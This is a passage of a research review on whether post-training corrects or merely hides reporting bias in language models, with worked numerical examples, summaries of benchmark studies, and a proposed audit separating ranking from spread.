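To separate the two explanations, researchers could take the probabilities that a base model and its tuned version give to each possible amount x, and fit

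log(π_tuned(x) / π_base(x)) = a · log π_base(x) + b · v(x) + constant,

where v(x) is how much people approve of that amount. Sharpening would make a positive. A pull toward the ideal that comes from tuning would make b positive. If the whole pull came from text, both models would lean toward the ideal but b would be about zero. The approval ratings should come from people instead of the model, so that tuning can't change the standard along with the answers. Fitting the equation to models saved after each stage, as the developers of OLMo provide, would show which stage adds the pull.

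Researchers could test the cause more directly by training two copies of one base model on the same pairs of answers, with raters' approval favouring high amounts for one copy and low amounts for the other. If the copies' answers moved in opposite directions on quantities absent from the training pairs, approval would be the cause. Counting the amounts stated in the base model's training text would then show how much of the remaining bias the model had learned from what people wrote.

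## Whether post-training corrects reporting bias

Suppose that something happens the common way 90% of the time and a rare way the other 10%. Writers mention the rare case disproportionately often, so a base model gives the common case a probability of only 70%. If post-training only sharpened these probabilities, it would at first make the model more accurate. Squaring them and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the common case 84.5%, and raising them to a power of about 2.6 instead gives it the true 90%. An exponent of 6 goes too far, giving the common case 99.4% and the rare case about 1 in 160 instead of 1 in 10.

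These figures are illustrative. The table adds a second invented example in which text mentions the less common case more often, as it does with bananas, so the base model gives the common case 40%.

| Exponent | Common case, if text says 70/30 | Common case, if text says 40/60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 30.8% |
| 2.6 | 90.1% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 22.9% |
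| 6 | 99.4% | 8.1% |

Sharpening helps only when the most common case in reality is also the most frequent in text. If that case is second in text, sharpening makes the model worse by lowering the case's probability, to 22.9% with an exponent of 3.

Even if text always got the order right, no single exponent would suit every item. The exponent that restores the true share is

k = log(world odds) / log(text odds),

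which in the first example is log 9 / log(7/3), or about 2.6. Other things might also get a 70/30 split in text when the true split is 75/25, which calls for an exponent of 1.3, or 99/1, which calls for 5.4. A model that sharpens everything by 2.6 will exaggerate the first majority and understate the second.

Preference training can do more than sharpen the model's existing distribution, because raters reward particular answers. The target policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. In the reversed case, the model starts at 40% for the common case, and the true rate is 90%. With a β of 0.1, the target is 83% if 55% of raters prefer the common case, 90% if 56.5% do, and 97.5% if 60% do.

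So preference training can correct a model that ranks a rare case above a common one, but how often the model then gives each answer depends on how many raters prefer it. If all the raters knew which case was common, nearly all of them would choose it, and the model would then give it almost every time.

### Asking for the obvious

The best argument that post-training corrects reporting bias is that instruction-tuning examples contain obvious facts that ordinary text leaves out. Reporting bias arises because writers skip what readers already assume, so few stories mention that the bananas were yellow. But people who are asked what colour bananas are will say "yellow", and so will people who write example answers for instruction tuning.

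*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on image descriptions. In linguistics, the *question under discussion* is the stated or implied question that a remark answers. Someone who captions a photograph without knowing what the reader wants to know has no reason to count the cats or mention what is missing.

The researchers had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. The instructions from COCO, an older collection of captions, didn't ask for any particular kind of information. Those from two newer data sets, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, asked for counts and positions of objects. The researchers' own instructions also asked for negation (what is absent or untrue) and for what comes before or after the scene. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

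| Information in the caption | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People could evidently describe all of these things, and they did so more often when asked, but even then only negation appeared in more than half of the captions. The photographs were the same throughout, so differences between images can't explain the increase.

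A training experiment suggests that a model can benefit from a higher proportion of counting examples. Kamath and colleagues trained one model further on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, and its score on a counting test rose from 49.8 to 54.4. When only 6.9% of the same number of examples involved counting, it reached 50.7. The extra counting examples came from an existing set of questions, so the experiment tests the proportion of such examples, not the captions themselves.

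This evidence is a limited analogy for instruction tuning. It concerns image descriptions, and the researchers left out colours such as the banana's because models trained on images already handle them. The instructions also changed which kinds of fact people mentioned, but that doesn't make the mentions proportional to how often things occur. About half the captions contained a negation under the new instructions, and there is no true frequency of negation to compare that with.

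The correction was also narrow. Asking people for counts and positions barely increased their use of "before" and "after", and requiring longer captions mostly led them to write more of what they already tended to mention. If example answers work the same way, a set with many questions about everyday objects could teach a model their usual colours without changing its sense of how common plane crashes are.

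Having a language model write the examples, as developers now often do, does not help much either. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training data under instructions to mention counts and positions. Words that suggest counting appeared in 12.4% of the data, but only an estimated 6.0% contained real counting, compared with 10.4% of COCO's human captions. Kamath and colleagues attribute this partly to false descriptions by GPT-4, such as "left of" where it should have written "right of".

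Asking for the typical case changes a model's answers even without post-training. Liu and colleagues found that five solved examples in the prompt were enough to bring PaLM's answers about colour closer to people's judgments than to the colours reported in text. Instruction tuning could make this behaviour the default, so users wouldn't have to supply the examples. That would be an improvement, although the base model already had the ability.

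### What raters can and can't correct

Raters can add a different correction by rejecting absurd answers. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), 50 people rated the likelihood of various events from 0 to 100. Ordinary events such as baking a cake in an oven averaged 92.2, improbable ones such as washing your hair with detergent averaged 45.6, and impossible ones such as baking a cake in a freezer averaged 5.0. People with judgments like these will mark down an answer in which a cake bakes in a freezer. They would probably also have marked down GPT-2's story about the blood from the faucet, unless they had asked for a horror story.

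Later training stages can also make answers more accurate. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that DPO increased the number of supported factual claims OLMo 3 7B made, although it also increased refusals. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then raised the share of claims that were supported. This is only weak evidence that post-training corrects reporting bias, because a claim can be true and still concern something unusual. For example, a biography containing only supported facts may still leave out everything its subject did on an ordinary day.

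The slider ratings also show how little raters can tell us about proportions. Improbable events scored about half as high as ordinary ones, but people surely don't wash their hair with detergent half as often as with shampoo. The slider ran from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", so raters had no reason to make their scores proportional to frequency. A rater with this sense of likelihood can tell an ordinary event from an odd one, but not whether the ordinary one makes up 70% or 95% of cases.

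Raters would do better if they compared stated percentages and looked them up, but a rater with many answers to judge has little incentive to open a health survey. Without checking, two answers that put the share of Americans with some condition at 4% and 9% can sound equally sensible. People also make mistakes on questions that need no research. In a test described in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024), a bakery is north of a man who then turns around, and participants often wrongly accepted that the bakery was now south of him.

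Preference data probably contain few comparisons that depend on how common something is. Most requests are for things like advice, code or an essay, and two answers to the same request seldom differ mainly in how common they make something seem. Nobody seems to have counted such pairs, so this is an inference from what people usually ask. If it is right, preference training affects what a model treats as common mostly as a side effect of rewarding something else.

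A language model used as the rater may add its own bias. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which models that judge answers prefer a commonly known fact or idiom to an answer that fits the request more precisely. This bias would help when the familiar fact is correct and hurt when somebody asks about an exception, but it would not indicate the percentage of cases in which the fact holds.

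There is also evidence that tuned models rely more on what sounds believable. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, asked models whether arguments were logically valid. Some arguments were about real things and others about invented ones, as in "All zint are thade". Whether a conclusion is believable shouldn't affect the answer. But text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model with instruction tuning and RLHF, correctly rejected invalid arguments 65 percentage points more often when their conclusions were unbelievable than when they concerned invented things. For the base GPT-3 model, the difference was 4 points. For Mistral 7B, the difference rose from 5 points to 31 after tuning.

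The comparison exaggerates the change if the base models couldn't do the task, since a model that guesses shows no bias. The researchers also read the base models' answers from probabilities and the tuned models' from generated text. Still, the result is consistent with tuned models being more likely to reject what sounds absurd. That would remove some of the lurid events that early models overproduced. But plane crashes are believable, so a preference for believable answers would not correct for the thousands of mentions each one receives.

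### Likely and unlikely events

The most direct evidence comes from tests of whether a model gives a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. *Event knowledge in large language models* reports such a test of five base models on 1,215 sentence pairs. The models almost always gave a higher probability to possible events than to impossible ones. For example, they rated a teacher buying a laptop as more probable than a laptop buying a teacher. They were less reliable when both events were possible but one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring a nanny. The researchers did not test tuned models.

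In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Falcon and MPT). They scored each sentence by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. They thought it reasonable to expect the tuned versions to do better, partly because base models might be more susceptible to reporting bias. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the more plausible sentence got the higher score. The last column gives the same percentage for average human ratings.

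| Pair | Mistral, base | Mistral, tuned | Falcon, base | Falcon, tuned | MPT, base | MPT, tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely or unlikely (nanny tutors boy, boy tutors nanny) | 82 | 73 | 79 | 74 | 71 | 71 | 95 |
| Possible or impossible (teacher buys laptop, laptop buys teacher) | 95 | 93 | 97 | 94 | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| Typical or less typical (actor wins award, actor wins battle) | 91 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 93 | 93 | 99 |

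Tuning did not bring the expected improvement. It made no difference to MPT and generally little to the others, and only three of the nine differences were statistically significant. The largest change was Mistral's loss of nine points on the likely and unlikely events, which were the hardest pairs to begin with. Mistral also gained two points on the typical events, and Falcon lost three on the impossible ones.

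Much of the tuned models' disadvantage came from sentences in the active voice. Tuning may have made the probabilities more sensitive to wording. A change in who the models rate as likely to tutor whom would not easily explain the result, because the passive sentences describe the same events.

The measure can't detect sharpening because it depends only on which sentence in a pair is more probable. Raising the probabilities of whole sentences to a power keeps their order, so a model could become far more extreme and get the same score. MPT's results didn't change, but its probabilities may have changed a lot or not at all. Mistral's drop must involve more than sharpening, because some pairs changed order.

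The study also tests reporting bias only partially. It used people's ratings of how plausible or common events were, rather than counts of how often they happen. In most pairs, writers presumably also mention the more plausible event more often, such as an actor winning an award, so a model that had learned only text frequencies could do well. Distinguishing correction from sharpening requires pairs in which writers mention the rarer event more often, and the study did not select for these.

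Results from short contexts were just as mixed. "The girl had a little beak" is odd by itself but reasonable after a sentence about a canary costume. Kauf and colleagues tested whether models gave "beak" a higher probability after the costume sentence than after an irrelevant one. All three base models did so in at least 97% of cases, while their tuned versions did so in 90% to 96%. Tuning made Mistral and Falcon better, and MPT slightly worse, at the simpler task of recognizing that a beak suits a bird better than a girl.

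*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* extends the comparison to twenty models, six of them tuned, with up to 70 billion parameters. Its questions cover basic knowledge of space, physical objects and social relations. Instruction tuning did not consistently raise or lower scores based on sentence probabilities. The best model, a tuned version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 80%, compared with 95% for people. The paper excluded tuned models that need a chat template, so its results may not hold for the heavily tuned assistants most people use.

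Base models also make an error that sharpening would worsen. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 base models on pairs such as a car getting a parking ticket from "the explorer" or from "the brake". Only the explorer could conceivably write a ticket, but "brake" is more closely related to cars. Every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time on pairs like this, and larger models did no better. Raising those probabilities to a power would strengthen the preference for the brake. The researchers excluded tuned models because they wanted to study prediction, so it remains unknown whether preference training corrects the error.

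### When probabilities and answers disagree

Kauf and colleagues also asked the models directly, and for Mistral this reversed the result. When the prompt listed the nanny and boy sentences and asked which was more plausible, the tuned version was right 84% of the time and the base version 63%. The tuned version's answers were about as accurate as the base version's sentence probabilities, which were right 82% of the time. Tuning seems to have made the same knowledge available in answers while making sentence probabilities slightly less accurate.

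This may oversimplify the results. A differently worded prompt left both versions of Mistral at chance, and Falcon and MPT were at chance on every prompt. All three are old, small models, and current ones are much better at following such requests. But the pattern is consistent with the population benchmarks, where tuned models usually did better when they stated percentages than when researchers read their token probabilities.

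Other research also suggests that models hold more information about plausibility than their sentence probabilities show. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) averaged the differences between a model's internal states for pairs of probable, improbable and impossible sentences to find directions that separate the states by plausibility. For models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified new sentences at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better.

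The internal directions also matched people's judgments more closely than sentence probabilities did. Only 5% of people said that somebody could be about to clean a cloud. A statistical model that used the internal directions from Gemma 2 9B predicted 9%, while one that used sentence probabilities predicted 57%. For staying awake for five years, the share of people was again 5%, and the two models predicted 25% and 60%, respectively.

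If a base model already has the knowledge, post-training could correct reporting bias just by changing how the model turns its internal states into answers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) offers some support for this. When the researchers copied internal states from a base model into its post-trained version, the base model's representations of facts still worked. Copying in the other direction often failed, which suggests that post-training also adds new representations.

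But post-training can also make a model's answers worse. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by 0.34 on average, on a scale where zero means no ability to tell the two apart. However, when the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong despite representing the truth internally.

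One of Laubrock's results concerns prompts that stated a *base rate*, meaning how common one kind of text was in the set. If the stated share of AI texts is 90% instead of 50%, a consistent judge should multiply the odds of "AI" by nine. Base models adjusted their odds too little. Tuning increased the adjustment, in most cases beyond the correct amount. This resembles the worked example, where moderate sharpening moves 70% toward 90% and stronger sharpening moves it past 90%. The resemblance may be superficial, since here the frequency was in the prompt and the models did not have to remember it.

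When Laubrock added only 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the fine-tuning data, the model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. On chat messages they became inverted, and the model tended to mistake human messages for the AI's. Developers could probably correct a model's sense of how common things are in a chosen subject with a modest number of accurate examples, but this result gives them a reason to check the subjects they left out.

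### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have run colour or event-frequency tests on the same model before and after each stage of its training. The early work on colour and everyday actions used models with little or no post-training, and the later studies of training stages measured variety, calibration or predictions about survey answers.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) comes closest to testing whether post-training corrects reporting bias. It asks models which colours they associate with 199 words, and compares models with and without preference training. But four of the five comparisons start from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model. The experiment also measures the variety of the answers, not their accuracy, and a word such as "obligation" has no correct colour.

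There is weak evidence that text frequencies still influence which colours models associate with objects after tuning. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, counted which colours appear with various objects in a sample of training text, then checked whether tuned models clearly preferred the most frequent colour. In a small tuned Llama model, a clear preference was more likely when the gap in counts between the top two colours was larger, but the gap predicted the preference only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.62). The researchers did not test base models, so the result can't show whether tuning weakened the link. It also doesn't isolate reporting bias, because the most-mentioned colour is often the true one, as with green broccoli.

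The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Karouzos and colleagues used copies of OLMo 3 7B from each stage and Paik and colleagues have already collected human colour ratings. Researchers could count colour phrases in OLMo's own training text, much as *Shades of Zero* describes for an earlier OLMo model. The most informative objects would be those mentioned most often with the wrong colour. Sharpening would make the model more certain of that colour, while a real correction would change the order. Objects whose colours are already in the right order would show whether the proportions had improved as well, but only if someone counted how often the real objects have each colour.

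## Whether post-training makes reporting bias harder to detect

Post-training could leave a model's distorted frequencies in place while removing the signs of them. The argument has three steps:

1. If a model's answers vary, anyone who collects enough of them can see that the proportions are wrong.
2. If its answers have collapsed, almost nothing appears except the top one.
3. If the top answer is correct, the model passes tests of the typical case, although its frequencies for everything else may be as wrong as before, or worse.

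Gordon and Van Durme's counts of travel accidents can illustrate how post-training could make reporting bias harder to detect. Suppose a base model names each kind of vehicle in a crash as often as web text does, and post-training then sharpens those probabilities with an exponent of 6 (an invented figure).

| | Car | Motorcycle | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual US crashes, 2006 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.002% |
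| Base model that matches the text | 66.7% | 10.3% | 23.0% |
| The same model after sharpening | 99.8% | 0.001% | 0.17% |

In a hundred answers from the base model, about 23 would be airplanes, and most people would notice that this is absurd. A hundred answers from the sharpened model would probably include no airplanes, and "car" is the correct answer to the question of which crash is most common. But the sharpened model assigns an airplane crash about 128 times the probability of a motorcycle crash, up from about twice in the base model. In reality, motorcycle crashes outnumbered airplane crashes by more than 1,200 to 1.

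Accuracy scores that count only the top answer, such as those Liu and colleagues reported for colours, would miss this.

The hidden order of the lower-ranked answers matters when the top answer is unavailable. A novelist who asks for a crash that doesn't involve a car would nearly always get an airplane crash. Auditors can find the next answer by ruling out the top one, as Jang and colleagues did when they excluded 42 and got 37. Raising the temperature can also bring back the other answers, if the auditor is allowed to raise it far enough.

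Collapse doesn't hide every error. If the most common case in text isn't the most common case in the world, a collapsed model gives the wrong answer nearly every time, and a single question about bananas is enough to reveal the error. The argument therefore applies mainly to the frequencies of answers other than the top one. It remains a hypothesis for reporting bias, because nobody has measured how those frequencies change across the stages of training. The closest evidence comes from research on social stereotypes.

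### Declining to answer

A model's estimates can also be hidden when it declines to answer. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024) compared 30 models on several tests of social bias. One test, BBQ, includes questions that give too little information to choose between two people. The model can pick the stereotyped answer, the opposite one or "unknown", which is correct. Another test, UnQover, also gives too little information but offers only two answers. Tuned models often chose "unknown" in BBQ but favoured stereotypes in UnQover, especially the smaller models.

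The score that Jeong and colleagues used for ambiguous BBQ questions falls when a model declines more often, even if its other answers are as biased as before. The formula is

score = (1 − accuracy) · (2 · stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown" − 1).

Suppose a base model picks a person in 60 of 100 questions and follows the stereotype in 45 of them. Its accuracy is 40%, so its score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. After tuning, it picks a person in only four questions and follows the stereotype in three. Its score falls to 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, although three quarters of its picks follow the stereotype in both cases.

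Declining to answer some questions can even make a model's remaining answers more biased. Tuning led Llama 3.2 3B to replace many of its answers with "unknown", more often when they went against the stereotype than when they followed it. On questions that contained enough information to answer, its bias score rose from 17.7 to 31.0, where 100 means that every answer other than "unknown" was stereotyped.

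Tuning also reduced bias in some models. On the same questions, Llama 3.1 8B's bias score fell from 31.4 to 4.8. This score leaves out "unknown" answers, so declining more often doesn't automatically lower it. In seven of the twelve pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model scored closer to neutral than the base model. In the other five it scored further from neutral, though only slightly in three of them.

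Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly suppresses stereotypes instead of removing them, partly because they found that the internal states of base and tuned models remained very similar. This similarity is weak evidence, because the states could remain similar overall even if tuning had changed the small part of them that matters for stereotypes.

Better evidence comes from comparing explicit tests, which use direct questions about a group, with implicit tests, which measure associations indirectly. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two small Llama 3.2 models during alignment training. Their explicit bias fell to nearly zero, but their implicit bias stayed roughly stable. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports similar early results for racial bias, where RLHF did not meaningfully change the covert biases present after pretraining.

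*Aligned but Blind* (2025) argues that tuning can make implicit bias worse. In its tests, tuned Llama 3 models often failed to represent "black" and "white" as racial terms when the context was ambiguous. The researchers think this failure stops the models from recognising a stereotype and suppressing it. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) compares stereotyping of the same groups across seven types of task and finds that the amount depends on the task.

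The studies show that post-training can change a model's direct answers while leaving associations from earlier training in place. But they are about stereotypes, which are not the same as reporting bias, and many of their questions have no true frequency to check against. Developers have little reason to make a model decline questions about bananas or plane crashes. Declining is more likely to conceal reporting bias on subjects such as crime, where writers focus on unusual cases and developers also worry about offensive answers.

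### When the distribution remains available

How hard a bias is to detect depends on how people look for it. Tuned models can often state a distribution more accurately than they can sample from it, as most general-purpose models did in *BehaviorBench*. Researchers can also examine the base model directly if the developer has released it.

These replies to the concealment argument are good when they apply, but often they don't. As Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) note in *Spectrum Tuning*, many companies restrict access to the base versions of their models. A model that declines a question may also decline to give percentages. And people who ask for a story or a set of example patients have no particular reason to ask for the distribution behind it.

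Stated distributions can also omit rare cases. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to predict where travellers would fly by assigning probabilities to 300 US airports. For trips from Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B gave 19 airports a probability above zero in one reply and 32 across twenty replies. Asking only once would have missed many of the destinations to which the model gave some chance, and even twenty replies left out most of the list.

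When the researchers repeated the request, each model's most likely destinations soon stopped changing, but different models gave very different distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, ranged from 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 when the researchers changed details of the prompt. The study tested consistency, not accuracy, but at most one of several conflicting distributions can be right, so an auditor can't assume that a stable stated distribution is correct.

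Single percentages have a different problem, because they tend to cluster near 0% or 100%. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how likely a statement was before and after they read new information. If a model starts at 100%, supporting information can't raise its answer, so the test can't detect whether the information influenced the model.

Asking for five estimates, each with a weight, and averaging them reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 set-ups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In some set-ups, it also made the estimates change noticeably less in response to new information. The statements had no known true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the less extreme answers were more accurate.

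### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues designed *verbalized sampling* to recover variety from a collapsed model without retraining it. They prompt the model to write five answers to each request, with a numeric probability for each, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. In another version, they ask for unusual answers, each with a probability below 10%. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, stays the same.

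The researchers reason that even a collapsed model's most probable reply can contain variety if the user asks for it. A plain list of jokes doesn't show which are more common, but a list with probabilities can contain the base model's whole distribution. They prove that such a reply could exist, but the proof assumes that the model writes down the right probabilities, which only experiments can confirm.

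In one experiment, versions of Tülu 3 70B from each stage of training wrote poems. The base model's diversity score, based on how far apart the poems' embeddings were, was 45.4%. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30%. After DPO, verbalized sampling kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for ordinary requests.

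That result is impressive for variety, but it is weaker evidence of what the base model treats as common, because the measure compares the poems with each other, not with the base model's poems. The model also writes all five poems in one reply, so it can avoid repeating earlier ones, which isn't possible when a base model's poems are sampled independently.

On some tasks, asking for a plain list gives most of the same benefit. The table compares the methods in several of Zhang and colleagues' tests. People rated diversity from 1 to 4. Each of the 40 factual questions had at least 20 correct answers.

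| Test | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Diversity of poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Diversity of stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Correct answers found for the 40 questions | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| KL divergence of dice rolls from equal shares | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The probabilities added little for jokes and factual questions but more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little advantage in asking for probabilities on simple questions. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it gave 92.8% of the correct ones when asked only for all the answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

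A list can show which answers a model is able to give. An auditor also needs the probability of each answer, and needs to know what that probability measures, to determine how common the model treats the answer as being.

### What the US-states test measured

In the US-states test, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for every possible answer, each with a probability "relative to the full distribution". The models' developers haven't released their training text, so the researchers instead used RedPajama, which contains about 900 million web documents.

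| KL divergence from web text | One answer at a time | Plain list | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.89 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.16 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The first column is so high partly because KL divergence heavily penalises leaving states out. The lists are a more useful comparison because every state appeared in them equally often. The stated probabilities were much closer to the text than equal shares were, so the models had evidently learned something about which names are common. The researchers present the result as a proof of concept on a simple task.

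They also call the text counts the "ground truth", which makes sense if the aim is to recover the variety of a base model. But as Jhang points out, the target in this test is how often each answer occurs in a body of text, not how likely an event is to happen. A method that perfectly recovered the base model's distribution would also recover its reporting bias.

In the crash example, perfect recovery would bring airplanes back up to 23% of the answers. The total variation distance between the answers and actual crashes would rise from 0.02 for the sharpened model to 0.31, so the answers would be more varied but much less accurate. Agreement with text is therefore a warning sign for anyone who wants to know how often things happen.

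The states test can't show how much of the agreement came from text frequency, because writers presumably mention populous states more often, and the models may have been using what they know about population. Washington would help separate the two explanations, because it ranks near the top in the text counts but only thirteenth in population. Comparing the stated probabilities with a census would have been an easy addition.

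Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments provides better evidence that verbalized sampling can bring a model closer to reality. Models played people being urged to donate to charity, and the researchers compared the simulated donations with real ones from 200 conversations. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance) averaged 0.39 for ordinary requests, 0.29 for lists and 0.20 for the better of two versions of verbalized sampling.

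The simulated donations had a more realistic spread, but the models were hardly better at predicting how much a particular person would give. The error for individual conversations fell only from 0.65 to 0.63 on average.

### Training a model on distributions

Spectrum Tuning changes the model instead of the prompt. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks with many possible answers, such as different people's survey responses or random draws from a set of numbers. Each training example describes the task, usually followed by several answers from the same person or random process. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it.

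The loss is the same as in instruction tuning, but the examples differ. If 30% of the draws from an urn are red, the loss is lowest when the model gives red a probability of 30%. The researchers train on each example only once because repeated passes can cause overconfidence.

They started from the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They compared the models' token probabilities with real distributions in seven data sets kept out of training, including opinion surveys and film ratings. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence across models and data sets.

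| Model | Divergence from the real distribution |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 |
| Ordinary instruction-tuned | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from base | 0.069 |
| Spectrum Tuning, starting from instruction-tuned | 0.069 |

Compared with the base models, Spectrum Tuning improved the match in ten of 21 comparisons, made no clear difference in ten and made it worse in one. It also helped the models give a wider range of valid answers. In 100 attempts at tasks such as generating items that meet a stated requirement, the Gemma version produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary tuned version.

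In the last row of the table, the ordinary tuned models had much worse token probabilities than models that had never gone through that training, but Spectrum Tuning brought them to the same average. Its training examples did not include the test data sets, so ordinary post-training had probably hidden much of the relevant knowledge rather than destroyed it. Some of the improvement could instead come from learning general habits, such as avoiding extreme probabilities.

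One weakness of the comparison with ordinary tuned models is that Sorensen and colleagues measured token probabilities and didn't ask those models to state percentages, which is usually how they do best. The three spectrum-tuned models were fairly small. They generally did worse than ordinary tuned models on standard tests with one correct answer, and they often failed to follow precise instructions about length.

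Spectrum Tuning would not correct reporting bias by itself either. Most of its data record people's answers and preferences, so the model learns how people respond, which may differ greatly from how often events happen. To teach it how often crashes happen, developers would need examples in proportion to real crashes. If they took the examples from news stories instead, the same method would teach the model to match the distortion in news coverage more accurately.

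### An audit that separates ranking from spread

An audit of reporting bias should start with things whose frequency is known both in the world and in text. Official statistics can supply real-world frequencies for crashes, causes of death or occupations. Researchers can count mentions in the model's own training text if the developer has released it, as OLMo's has. The audit should include some pairs in which the rarer thing is mentioned more often, such as airplane crashes compared with motorcycle crashes, and others in which the more common thing is mentioned more often but the rarer one is still overrepresented.

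The auditors would then test the same model after pretraining and after each later stage. Each time, they would use repeated sampling, token probabilities and stated percentages, with the same solved examples in the prompt, so that a change of method wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of training. Each question would name a population and a year. Some questions would rule out the top answer, and others would remove the option of declining. The auditors would report how often the model declined separately from the bias in its remaining answers.

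Sampling alone would miss many rare cases. The auditors would need about 130 answers for a 95% chance of seeing something that occurs 2.3% of the time, as motorcycle crashes do here. Airplanes account for only about one in 53,500 of these crashes, so the auditors would have to rely on token probabilities or stated frequencies for them.

Ranking and spread need separate scores. A simple ranking score is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, and total variation distance can score the proportions. To find out whether the model's estimates follow text or the world, the auditors could fit

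log(q_i/q_j) = a · log(w_i/w_j) + b · log(t_i/t_j)

to pairs of items, where q is the model's probability, w the world frequency and t the text frequency. If the model matches the world, a is 1 and b is 0. If it matches text, a is 0 and b is 1. Sharpening multiplies both by the exponent.

The table applies these scores to the three kinds of crash.

| Model | Pairs in the right order | Total variation distance | a | b |
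|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches text | 2 of 3 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| Matches text, sharpened by 6 | 2 of 3 | 0.02 | 0 | 6 |
| Matches the world | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Matches the world, sharpened by 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |

The two sharpened models have the same distance to two decimal places, but only one ranks the items in the right order. An audit that reported only distance would show a large correction from post-training in both cases. Three items are enough for an illustration, but a real audit would need many, including plenty for which text and the world differ. Otherwise, it couldn't separate a from b.

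If post-training conceals reporting bias, b should rise from stage to stage in the sampled answers and token probabilities while a stays near zero. Asking the model for percentages would show whether direct questions about frequency still reveal the bias. If post-training corrects the bias, a should move toward 1 and b toward 0, and the model should start to rank motorcycle crashes as more common than airplane crashes.

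If a commercial model has no public base version, outsiders could test only the finished model. They could estimate how often things are mentioned in text from a public collection such as RedPajama, then check whether the model's estimates are closer to those frequencies or to real-world ones. They could not determine which stage of training produced the result.
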